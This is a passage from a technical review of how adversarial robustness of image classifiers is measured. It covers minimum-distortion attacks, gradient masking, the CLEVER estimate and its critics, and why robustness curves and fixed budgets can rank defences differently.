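The zero gradients stopped the 2013 L-BFGS search, DeepFool, and the attack that the designers had used in their own tests, which changes only the most influential pixels. An earlier version of that attack avoided the rounding by working from the logits, but it failed too. It gave equal weight to every change in a logit, including changes for labels that could not become the prediction, and distillation magnified these changes. The fast gradient sign method still failed after its users divided the logits by T to restore the gradient, and Carlini and Wagner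 could not explain why.

They built three minimum-distortion attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes misclassification, one each for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. For a target label t, the ℓ2 attack minimises

$$\|r\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x+r)_i - Z(x+r)_t,\;0\Big),$$

where Z(x + r) are the logits for the altered image. The second term measures how far the target's logit trails the highest of the others, and it reaches zero when the target draws level. Since the formula uses logits, the rounding in the softmax no longer matters. A binary search looks for the smallest c that still produces a success, because a large c makes the search rush towards the target label and neglect the size of the perturbation. The attack also starts from several random points near the image, in case one search gets stuck.

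The ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, because a count of changed pixels has no useful gradient. After each run, it restores the pixel that contributed least and excludes it from further changes. It stops when changing only the remaining pixels is no longer enough to succeed. For ℓ∞, penalising only the largest change made the search swing back and forth between two pixels, so the attack penalises the part of every change that exceeds a threshold. It lowers the threshold by 10% each time all the changes fit below it.

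All three attacks succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. The mean distortions below are for attacks that targeted a random wrong label.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. Their MNIST results support this better than their CIFAR-10 results. Distortions rose by 13% to 25% on MNIST, but the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distortions rose by about 80% on CIFAR-10. Even after that rise, the ℓ∞ distortion was 0.023, or about 6 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. On MNIST, the attack needed to change an average of 19 pixels, while the original claim allowed 112. The best later estimate of robust accuracy within that limit is 3.6%, from Brendel and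 colleagues.

Carlini and Wagner also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. In the original work, the success rate of the pixel-picking attack had fallen from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100, and they saw the same decline when they repeated the test. With their own ℓ2 attack, the mean distance had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05), so raising the temperature had made the pixel-picking attack fail more often without making the network harder to fool.

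They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an undefended network, requiring the target class's logit to exceed all others by a margin κ, and tested them on the distilled network. With κ = 40, every image fooled it. Between two ordinary networks, a margin of about 20 was enough for a success rate near 100%.

### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation is a case of gradient masking. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, uses the term for any defence that works by making the gradient useless to attacks, for example by making it tiny, noisy or wrongly directed. He adds that designers can do this without meaning to, or without knowing it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and argues for a metric of how strongly a network masks its gradients.

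The right attack depends on how the defence hides the gradient. Attacks on a distilled network can use the logits. Some defences distort the loss only very close to each image, and a small random step before the attack can escape the distorted region. Others process the image before it reaches the network, using a step that has no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression or rounding each pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the computed gradient is zero.

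For such processing steps, Weng and colleagues point to a technique from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), called backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the image through the complete defended model to get its output. When computing the gradient, the attacker pretends that the processing step returned its input unchanged. If h is the processing step and f the network, this means

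$$\nabla_x f(h(x)) \approx \nabla f \text{ evaluated at } h(x).$$

The approximation works because compression and rounding are meant to leave the picture looking nearly the same, so h(x) is close to x. The attack then receives roughly the gradient it would have had without the defence.

Brendel and colleagues cite the same 2018 paper for the broader finding that almost all published defences had proved ineffective. An attack that stops too early may overestimate the distance by a few per cent, whereas an attack left with no gradient by masking may return a distance many times too large, or none at all.

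### Why two upper bounds do not rank two models

Suppose one paper reports a distortion of 1.2 for model A and another reports 0.9 for model B. If each attack may have overshot the true value by up to 50%, A's true value lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and B's between 0.6 and 0.9. These ranges overlap, so A could be at 0.8 and B at 0.9, which would make B more robust even though its reported distortion is 25% lower.

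If an attack can overestimate the minimum distortion by a factor of up to k, the ranking of two defences is certain only when the larger measured distortion is more than k times the smaller. Here the ratio is 1.33 and k is 1.5, so the ranking could be wrong. In practice nobody knows k, because finding it would require knowing the true minimum.

Using the same attack on both models removes one difference between the papers, but it doesn't solve the problem, because an attack can overshoot much more on one model than on another. Brendel and colleagues provide a real example. Their attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, usually far from the original, and then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Near the boundary, gradients are more likely to be informative. They compared it with the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack and with DDN, a faster ℓ2 attack, on several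 defended networks. On two of the MNIST networks, the median ℓ2 distortions were these:

| Attack | Adversarially trained network | Network with a provable defence |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 3.24 | 2.78 |
| DDN | 1.59 | 1.95 |
| Brendel and colleagues | 1.15 | 1.62 |

The adversarially trained network appears more robust than the other network under the Carlini–Wagner attack, but less robust under either of the other attacks. Careless settings are an unlikely explanation, since Brendel and colleagues tried up to 96 settings of the Carlini–Wagner attack and repeated each run five times. The attack still overestimated the minimum distortion by a factor of at least 2.8 on the adversarially trained network and at least 1.7 on the other, a large enough difference to reverse their order. The order could in principle change again, because 1.15 and 1.62 are also upper bounds.

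The overshoot can be smaller than this. On a defensively distilled MNIST network, the three attacks found median distortions of 1.09, 1.07 and 1.07. Such close agreement suggests that these values are near the true minimum, but doesn't prove it, because all three attacks rely on gradients and could miss the same adversarial examples.

### Proving a distance from below

A safe ranking would need a certified bound, which is a proved lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If we could prove that A has no adversarial example within 1.0 of an input, and an attack had fooled B at 0.9 from the same input, then A would be more robust than B on that input.

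One way to obtain it is to limit how fast the network's output can change. Suppose that the logit for "dog" is 6 and the next highest, for "cat", is 2. If the gap between them can shrink by at most 8 for each unit of distance, no perturbation shorter than 4/8 = 0.5 can turn the dog into a cat. The maximum rate of change is called a Lipschitz constant. For an input x with predicted label k, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove the lower bound

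$$\beta(x)=\min_{j\neq k}\frac{Z_k(x)-Z_j(x)}{L_j},$$

where L_j is the Lipschitz constant of the gap between labels k and j. For ℓ2 distances, L_j is the greatest Euclidean length of that gap's gradient. For ℓ∞ it is the greatest sum of the gradient's absolute values, because an attacker who may shift every pixel can profit from every slope at once.

L_j is hard to find. Szegedy and colleagues had bounded the rate for each layer of a network and multiplied the results, which gives a valid but often very loose limit. If each of ten layers can at most double a difference, the product is 1,024, even though there may be no perturbation that all ten layers double. The resulting lower bound on the distortion is then far too small to be useful. A local constant, which covers only the region around one image, gives a tighter bound but is much harder to compute in a deep network.

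Other methods build the proof into the training. The provable defence in the table above trains the network to do well in the worst case over a simplified region containing every set of internal activations an attacker could cause within the budget. Brendel and colleagues list its claimed MNIST result as 94.2% of images classified correctly under any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.1. The region also contains activations that no real input produces, so an image can fail this test without having an adversarial example within the budget. The guarantee usually applies to networks trained with the proof in mind, so such a method is poorly suited to comparing arbitrary models.

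### CLEVER, an estimated lower bound

Weng and colleagues wanted a score for any network, including large ImageNet classifiers, so they estimated the Lipschitz constant from samples. Their method, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), draws random points within a fixed distance of the image, computes the size of the gradient at each and records the largest value in each batch. Their experiments used 500 batches of 1,024 points. These points probably miss the largest gradient in the region, so CLEVER uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, to fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the recorded values. The upper end-point of this distribution is the estimate of L_j, and the score is the gap between the logits divided by that estimate.

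The scores were mostly smaller than the distances that attacks found, as a lower bound should be. For an undefended convolutional network on MNIST, the average ℓ2 score was 0.721 and the Carlini–Wagner attack's average distance was 1.500. Defensive distillation raised these to 0.865 and 1.548, which suggests a small improvement in robustness.

Some CLEVER scores in the same tables exceed the distance at which an attack succeeded, which is impossible for a true lower bound. Weng and colleagues also tested a defence that caps the output of each ReLU unit. On MNIST, with the least likely label as the target, the average CLEVER score for this network was 3.312, but the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled it at an average distance of 2.349 on the same images. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the ℓ2 score exceeded the attack's distance on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target label, though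 Weng and colleagues found that the excess on those images was fairly small.

Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and that gradient masking inflates CLEVER scores just as it inflates attack distances. His example puts a staircase function in front of an undefended network, rounding each pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255. This hardly changes the image or the network's accuracy, but the staircase's slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps. CLEVER samples gradients at random points, which almost never fall exactly on a jump. It therefore measures only zero gradients, as if the network were constant, and gives a highly vulnerable model an excellent score.

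A staircase function is technically outside CLEVER's scope, because the theory requires a function without jumps. Goodfellow answered this objection by replacing each jump with a short, steep ramp. The function then satisfies the theory, and narrowing the ramps can make the chance of a sample landing on one arbitrarily small. He also argued that rounding inside a computer can produce the same effect by accident, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. A user who gets a high score therefore can't tell whether the model is robust or the measurement failed.

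In their reply, Weng and colleagues pointed out that CLEVER uses the logits, which avoids the rounding in the softmax, and that its widely scattered samples are likely to escape a small region of masked gradients. They handled the staircase with backward pass differentiable approximation. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network by adding either JPEG compression or rounding to 8 brightness levels per colour. With random target labels, the average score was 0.356 for the plain network, 0.278 with compression and 0.262 with rounding, so neither processing step had inflated the scores. They also stressed that CLEVER is a white-box tool for designers who know what their network contains.

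The reply works when the evaluator knows which component hides the gradient and can replace it. Goodfellow had already granted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in that case. The reply is weaker against his main concern, which was masking that nobody has noticed. Weng and colleagues argue that CLEVER avoids most rounding problems because it computes gradients by backpropagation, the standard layer-by-layer calculation, rather than by comparing outputs at neighbouring points. But the distilled networks' gradients had also vanished under backpropagation, until attackers used the logits instead. Even with accurate gradients, CLEVER gives a statistical estimate rather than a guarantee.

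### How wide is the gap?

Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, estimated upper and lower bounds on the adversarial distance for 500 CIFAR-10 images. For the upper bound, they ran two attacks on each image and kept the shorter distance. One was their own attack, which takes very small gradient steps and stops as soon as the label changes. The other depended on the norm, and for ℓ2 it was the Carlini–Wagner attack. They estimated the lower bound using CLEVER with its original settings of 500 batches of 1,024 samples. They tested an ordinary network, one trained on images with random noise and other random alterations, and one trained adversarially. The last column gives the attack distance divided by the CLEVER score.

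| Training | Norm | Mean attack distance | Mean CLEVER score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ1 | 3.66 | 0.178 | 20.6 |
| Ordinary | ℓ2 | 0.146 | 0.090 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 0.0052 | 0.0042 | 1.2 |
| Random noise | ℓ1 | 7.67 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| Random noise | ℓ2 | 0.305 | 0.161 | 1.9 |
| Random noise | ℓ∞ | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | ℓ2 | 1.78 | 0.402 | 4.4 |

A ratio below 1 means that the supposed lower bound is above the upper bound. For the noise-trained network under ℓ∞, this happened on 54% of images. Under ℓ2, the CLEVER score was too high on 14% to 17% of images even though the averages were in the right order, so the narrow gaps elsewhere are less reassuring than they look. Siedel and colleagues suspect that training on random noise made the network smooth at the random points that CLEVER samples, while leaving it steep in the directions an attacker would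 choose. This is close to the failure that Goodfellow predicted, although nobody had tried to mask its gradients.

More samples improve the estimate but take longer to compute. For the ordinary network under ℓ2, 37% of scores were impossible with 5 batches of 5 samples, compared with 15% at the full setting. The full setting took 18 to 33 hours per network under ℓ2 on a single graphics processor.

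Attack software can inflate the measured distance. Siedel and colleagues found that several attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a popular open-source library, were unsuitable for measuring distance. Its versions of projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes many small steps within a budget, continue after the label has changed until they use up the whole budget. The distance they return therefore reflects the user's chosen budget more than the model. Large steps also make the measurement too coarse. The ordinary network's mean ℓ∞ distance was 0.0052, but an attack that moves in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039, can only report multiples of that step. Siedel and colleagues used steps of 0.0003 instead.

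The adversarially trained network has the widest ℓ2 gap, from 0.40 to 1.78, and both ends are uncertain. CLEVER's estimate was too high on about 14% of the network's images. The attacks found no adversarial example for 4% of the images, and Siedel and colleagues assigned those the largest distance found for any other image. Their true distances could be larger or smaller, so the mean of 1.78 isn't strictly an upper bound. Intervals this wide could separate two adversarially trained networks only if the networks differed by far more than most papers report.

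## Accuracy at a fixed budget, and the curve behind both measures

Evaluators can rarely pin down an input's minimal distortion, but they can ask an easier question: is it larger than a chosen budget ε? Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs for which the answer is yes. Let m(x) be the minimal distortion of an input x, which is zero if the model already gets x wrong. Then

$$\text{Acc}(\varepsilon)=\Pr_x\left[m(x)>\varepsilon\right].$$

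An attacker may use the whole budget, so an input with a minimal distortion of exactly ε counts as misclassified. The robustness curve plots Acc(ε) for every ε. It starts at the clean accuracy and never rises, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) propose replacing scores at a single budget with the curve. They plot the error, 1 − Acc(ε), so their curves rise where an accuracy curve falls. They also define a margin curve, which counts any change from the model's original prediction. Every margin curve starts at zero, so it doesn't show differences in clean accuracy.

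### Mean, median and maximum on the curve

Models A and B from the earlier example were each tested on six inputs, so their curves step down by a sixth at every non-zero minimal distortion.

| Budget | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 83% | 83% | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 0% |
| Model B | 83% | 83% | 83% | 67% | 17% | 0% | 0% |

The area under a robustness curve equals the mean minimal distortion. To see why, draw a horizontal bar for each of the n inputs, with height 1/n and a length equal to the input's minimal distortion. Stack the bars with the longest at the bottom. The right-hand edge of the stack is the robustness curve, and each bar has an area of m(x)/n, so the total area is the mean. An input that the model already gets wrong has a bar of length zero. In symbols,

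$$\int_0^\infty \text{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\int_0^\infty \mathbf{1}[m(x)>\varepsilon]\,d\varepsilon\right]=\mathbb{E}_x[m(x)],$$

where **1**[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

For model A, the area is 0.4 × 5/6 + 0.1 × 4/6 + 0.1 × 3/6 + 0.1 × 2/6 + 3.1 × 1/6 = 1.0. The same calculation for model B gives 0.75. Both match the means calculated earlier. The maximum is the budget at which the curve reaches zero, 3.8 for A and 1.1 for B. The median is the budget at which the curve falls to one half. A's curve is at one half between 0.5 and 0.6, and B's between 0.8 and 0.9, so the usual convention of taking the midpoint gives medians of 0.55 and 0.85.

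The curves show why the two measures rank these models differently. At a budget of 0.5, A's accuracy is 50% and B's is 83%, yet A has the larger mean distortion. B is ahead at every budget from 0.4 to 1.0, which adds 0.2 to the area under its curve. A is ahead by only one input from 1.1 to 3.8, but that range is long enough to add 0.45 to A's area.

### Measuring a curve

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to draw a curve of accuracy against distortion budget from attack results. A minimum-distortion attack searches once per input, and the evaluator then counts how many of the resulting distances lie within each budget. With a fixed-budget attack, the evaluator runs a binary search on ε for each input to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds. Both methods give upper bounds on the true minimum distances, so the measured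 curve lies on or above the true one.

A measured curve can also rise as the budget grows, which a true curve cannot do. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, attacked networks with the fast gradient sign method at nine budgets from 0 to 0.3. On some CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy fell and then rose again at large budgets. They attribute the rise to saturated images, which push accuracy back towards chance. The attack uses its whole budget in one step, so it can overshoot an adversarial example that a smaller step would have found. A rising curve is therefore a sign that the attack is missing adversarial examples within its budget.

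Dong and colleagues applied 15 attacks to 16 published models, half of them for CIFAR-10 and half for ImageNet. Two of the CIFAR-10 models show the same kind of disagreement as A and B. One, called Convex, is a provable defence. The other, random self-ensemble or RSE, adds random noise inside the network and averages the resulting predictions. These are the results under the basic iterative method, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

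| Model | Clean accuracy | Median ℓ∞ distortion | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | 66.3% | 0.016 | 34.3% |
| RSE | 86.1% | 0.018 | 23.5% |

RSE has the larger median, but Convex has the higher accuracy at 8/255, or about 0.031. The curves must cross between 0.018 and 0.031. Two other white-box attacks also gave RSE the larger median and Convex the higher accuracy, while under DeepFool RSE was ahead on both measures.

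A curve is also only as reliable as the attack used to draw it. Against RSE, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's scores gave a median distortion of 0.293, about 16 times the white-box figure, and left accuracy at 79.7%. A full curve drawn with that attack would have been smooth but would have greatly overstated RSE's robustness. Dong and colleagues suspect that RSE's random predictions made the estimated gradients useless.

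They also plot accuracy at a fixed budget against the number of steps or queries an attack uses. Two models may both fall to zero accuracy, one after 10 steps and the other after 100. This curve measures the attacker's effort rather than the distance to an adversarial example, and the ranking of models can change along it too.

### Why fixed budgets became standard

Robust accuracy measures how often a model withstands an attacker with a fixed budget. If a model's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is 60%, an attacker who receives a random image and may change each value by up to 8 brightness steps will succeed 40% of the time. That probability cannot be calculated from a mean distortion of 0.04. Gilmer and colleagues add that robust accuracy is an average over the data, so it guarantees nothing about any particular input. Because each input counts only as a success or a failure, one extremely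 robust input cannot dominate the result, and a failed attack does not create an infinite distance.

A fixed budget also makes the attacker's search simpler. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, repeats the step

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\big(x_k+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla L(x_k,y))\big),$$

where α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and Π moves the image back inside the permitted region. Under ℓ∞, this last operation only has to clip each pixel. If a pixel started at 0.40, the budget is 0.03 and the step would take it to 0.45, the attack sets it to 0.43. A minimum-distortion attack has to keep the image on the wrong side of the model's decision boundary while shrinking the perturbation, and there is no simple formula for that boundary. Such attacks therefore use a penalty, as the 2013 search did, or treat the boundary as flat near the current image, as DeepFool does.

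A fixed-budget attack need not find the nearest adversarial example, because any misclassified point within the budget counts as a success. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the budget is often much larger than the minimal distortion for many inputs, so many different perturbations can succeed. They consider this a weakness because different attacks find different kinds of perturbation, which makes robust accuracy trustworthy only if the evaluator combines many attacks. They argue that an input's minimal distortion, by contrast, is a single number however many perturbations attain it.

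Their own results support this preference only in part. On one CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the strongest single solver reduced robust accuracy to 67.33%, and pooling the successes of two solvers lowered it only to 67.26%. Measured minimal distortions can vary much more between attacks because, although the minimal distortion is unique, an attack may fail to find it. For the same 88 CIFAR-10 images under ℓ1, one attack found a median distortion of 10.50 and the other 7.29, although the two nearly agreed under ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

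The third advantage is that researchers can train for the same quantity they test. Adversarial training looks for model parameters θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\leq\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\right].$$

The bracketed term is again the worst-case loss, so training aims for high robust accuracy at ε through a smoother loss. Since the training problem already includes a budget, it was natural to test with the same one. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021) observe in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* that the training and test budgets are usually identical.

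### Where the budgets come from

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, list the customary ℓ∞ budgets as 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They knew of no paper justifying these values. Liang and colleagues looked for a rigorous justification of the usual CIFAR-10 value of about 0.03 and found none. The RobustBench leaderboard requires the true label to stay the same within the budget, but Liang and colleagues note that many other values would also meet this requirement.

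Human perception does not determine what ε should be. Gilmer and colleagues point out that some images at distance exactly ε from an original look obviously different, while others would take a person a long time to tell apart from it. Raising or lowering ε changes the proportion of each kind but does not separate them.

The data do set an upper limit on the budget. Suppose two images of different classes are a distance d apart. The point halfway between them is d/2 from each, and any label the classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of them. Once the budget reaches d/2, no classifier can be robust on both images. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes in samples from several data sets and found 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a collection of German traffic signs. They place the start of the conflict at d, but by the halfway argument it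 starts at d/2, which is 0.44, 0.135 and 0.035 for these data sets. The limit therefore allows a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, but on the traffic signs that budget guarantees some failures. The limit still leaves a wide choice of budgets, since 8/255 is less than a quarter of the 0.135 limit for CIFAR-10.

If the budget is too large, accuracy under attack no longer measures the model's robustness. Liang and colleagues examined a perceptual distance, which compares the internal activations that two images produce in a separate network. Earlier work had used a budget of 0.5 on this scale. For one defended ImageNet network, they found adversarial examples well within 0.5 for each of 85 images. At that budget, four attacks on the network had success rates of 38.5%, 56.8%, 97.0% and 100% on the full validation set. Since the strongest attack always succeeded, the true robust accuracy was zero, and the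 other three rates were below 100% only because those attacks were weaker.

Designers can also tune a model to a known budget. If training pushes every input's minimal distortion to just above 0.1, the model scores 100% at a budget of 0.1 and may score 0% at 0.11. Risse and colleagues saw a milder sign of this in networks trained for a budget of 0.1 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey-level pictures of clothing. On both data sets, the slope of the robustness curve changed at about 0.1, which a test at that budget alone could not have shown. They say this could be a sign of overfitting to the budget, and their caution seems right because the change in slope could have another cause.

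### Rankings that change with the budget

Risse and colleagues also tested whether the choice of budget affects which defence looks best. They attacked five published CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent on the full test set. The networks shared a small architecture with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, and one used KW, Wong and Kolter's provable defence. The other two used maximum margin regularisation (MMR), a training penalty that pushes decision boundaries away from the training images. One of these combined MMR with adversarial training, and the other, MMR-UNIV, aimed for robustness in several norms at once. The table gives robust error, which is 1 minus robust accuracy.

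| Training | Error at 1/255 (ℓ∞) | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| KW | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| MMR + adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| MMR-UNIV | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training is the best of the four defences at 1/255. KW overtakes it by 4/255, and by 8/255 adversarial training has the highest error of the four. All three budgets are within the range papers on CIFAR-10 normally use, so a paper could have reported any one column without raising suspicion.

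Most of the gaps are too large to be due to the choice of test images. With 10,000 images, the standard error of each figure is at most half a percentage point, whereas KW goes from 5 points behind adversarial training to 19 points ahead. KW's last place at 8/255 is less certain, since it depends on a difference of 0.01. A better reason for caution is that the table has only one network per method, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary with retraining. Another is that the errors are lower bounds, so if the attack worked less well on KW than on the other networks, KW would look too robust by comparison.

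A drawing in the same paper shows how such a reversal can happen. Two decision boundaries separate the training points perfectly. One is smooth and passes within ε of half the points, but is more than 2ε from the rest. The other winds between the points and is between ε and 2ε from every point. At a budget of ε, the smooth boundary has a robust error of 0.5 and the winding one has an error of 0. At 2ε, the smooth boundary's error is still 0.5, but the winding one's rises to 1.

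Risse and colleagues then prove that reversals can follow any pattern. For any two finite sets of budgets with no value in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second. Their construction puts the inputs on a number line, and a small version needs only seven inputs.

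Suppose classifier P switches from label 0 to label 1 at −10, and classifier Q switches at +10. Four inputs have the true label 0, two at −11.5 and two at −13.5. Three have the true label 1, one at 10.5 and two at 12.5. Both classifiers label all seven correctly. The label-0 inputs are 1.5 or 3.5 from P's boundary, and the label-1 inputs are 0.5 or 2.5 from Q's. Each input is more than 20 from the other boundary. For small budgets, the label-0 inputs determine P's curve and the label-1 inputs determine Q's, so we can change one curve without changing the other.

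| Budget | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of P | 100% | 71% | 71% | 43% |
| Robust accuracy of Q | 86% | 86% | 57% | 57% |

P is more accurate at budgets 1 and 3, and Q is more accurate at 2 and 4. Adding more inputs at suitable distances would extend the pattern to any number of budgets. The proof shows that testing a few budgets can't determine the order at the others. Real networks need not alternate like this, and in the CIFAR-10 table no pair of networks changes order more than once.

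Risse and colleagues counted 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS 2019, ICLR 2020 and ICML 2020. Twelve gave results for a single budget, five for a handful, and only five for a wide range. Three of those last five studied randomised smoothing, which produces a certified radius for each input anyway.

### Does a curve settle the matter?

Risse and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both recommend the curve as the standard tool for comparisons. Sun and colleagues similarly suggest that papers on randomised smoothing replace the average certified radius with the full distribution of the underlying model's accuracy on noisy copies of each input. When one model's curve lies above another's at every budget, that model is more robust whichever budget is chosen. It also has a larger mean distortion and at least as large a median and maximum.

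Curves often cross, however, and a crossing is almost inevitable when a defence lowers clean accuracy. In Dong and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an undefended network had a clean accuracy of 92.6%, compared with 84.9% for TRADES, which won the NeurIPS 2018 contest. Under the basic iterative method at a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to 0% for the undefended network and 56.8% for TRADES. Even with a gap this large, ranking TRADES higher overall requires a judgement that budgets near zero matter less, because the undefended network is more accurate at a budget of zero.

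Summarising the curve in one number does not avoid that decision. Many summaries have the form

$$\int_0^\infty w(\varepsilon)\,\text{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon,$$

where w(ε) is the weight given to each budget. Robust accuracy at a fixed budget puts all the weight on one value of ε. The mean minimal distortion sets w(ε) = 1 everywhere, so for models A and B the budgets between 3.0 and 3.1 count as much as those between 0.3 and 0.4. Reporting a mean distance therefore implies a view about which budgets matter, even though no budget appears in the result. The median does not fit this formula, but it requires a choice too, since it fixes the accuracy at 50% and reports the budget.

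Bouniot and colleagues wanted a score that did not depend on a single budget, so they averaged accuracy over all budgets up to a limit:

$$\text{AUAC}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\text{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon.$$

By the same argument as before, this is the mean minimal distortion divided by ε_max, with any distance above ε_max counted as ε_max. The cap limits the influence of extremely robust inputs, but the choice of ε_max can change the ranking. Model B scores higher than model A at ε_max = 2 (0.375 to 0.35) but lower at ε_max = 3 (0.25 to 0.29).

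The choice of limit also changed the ranking of real networks. Bouniot and colleagues chose two limits for CIFAR-10 by looking at perturbed images. They judged the perturbation visible above 16/255, and thought a person would no longer recognise the object above 30/255. Up to the lower limit, adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 scored 52.56% and training with 8/255 scored 52.05%. Up to the higher limit, the scores were 34.93% and 36.07%. The best setting of Bouniot and colleagues' own defence on CIFAR-10 also changed with the limit. These differences are small, but papers often claim progress based on differences no larger.

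Kunhardt and colleagues also average over a chosen range, then divide by the accuracy at the start of that range so that models with different clean accuracies start from the same value. If the range starts at zero, the division has the same effect as excluding every input the model already gets wrong, and it favours models with low clean accuracy in the same way. They acknowledge that both ends of the range are an experimental choice.

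Whether a crossing matters depends on the budget at which it occurs. In Dong and colleagues' white-box tests, TRADES was ahead of standard adversarial training at a budget of 0.05 but behind it at 0.15. A budget of 0.15 is about 38/255, which is beyond the point where Bouniot and colleagues thought people could still recognise the object. A user who accepts their judgement can ignore the reversal there. That argument does not apply to the crossing between adversarial training and KW, which lies between 1/255 and 4/255, so the choice between those two networks depends on the size of the changes the user expects.

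A curve also describes only one norm. For a linear classifier with weights w, changing from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ divides every minimal distortion by ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, so the curve keeps its shape but shrinks along the budget axis. On a 784-pixel image, this factor is 28 if the classifier weights all pixels equally and 1 if it uses a single pixel. The curves of two classifiers can therefore shrink by very different amounts, and Risse and colleagues give an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞. For non-linear classifiers, even the shape can change. Göpfert and colleagues place a set of points at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from a curved boundary, so they all fail at the same ℓ2 budget. Under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the same points fail a few at a time as the budget grows.

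Changing the norm can reverse a ranking on CIFAR-10 too, even at the usual budgets. Risse and colleagues compared MMR-UNIV with a network that combined MMR and adversarial training for an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. That network was more robust than MMR-UNIV at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, but less robust at the ℓ2 budget it was trained for.

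## What has to match before two papers' figures can be compared

One paper may report a median distortion of 0.8 for its defence while another reports 0.5 for a rival defence. Even if both attacks came close to the true minimum distortion, the two numbers can measure different things. Arithmetic can correct some mismatches, such as different pixel scales. Others, such as different norms, usually require a new experiment.

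### Norms do not convert

For any perturbation r of an image with n values,

$$\|r\|_\infty\leq\|r\|_2\leq\sqrt n\,\|r\|_\infty.$$

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of a perturbation are equal when only one value changes, and the ℓ2 norm is √n times as large when all n values change by the same amount. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and √3,072 is about 55.4, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 distortion of up to about 1.74. That is more than three times 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. But the ℓ2 budget allows a single value to change by 0.5, about 16 times as much as the ℓ∞ budget allows, so each budget permits perturbations that the other forbids. If one model has a robust accuracy of 60% at the ℓ∞ budget and another has 65% at the ℓ2 budget, these figures don't show which model is more robust.

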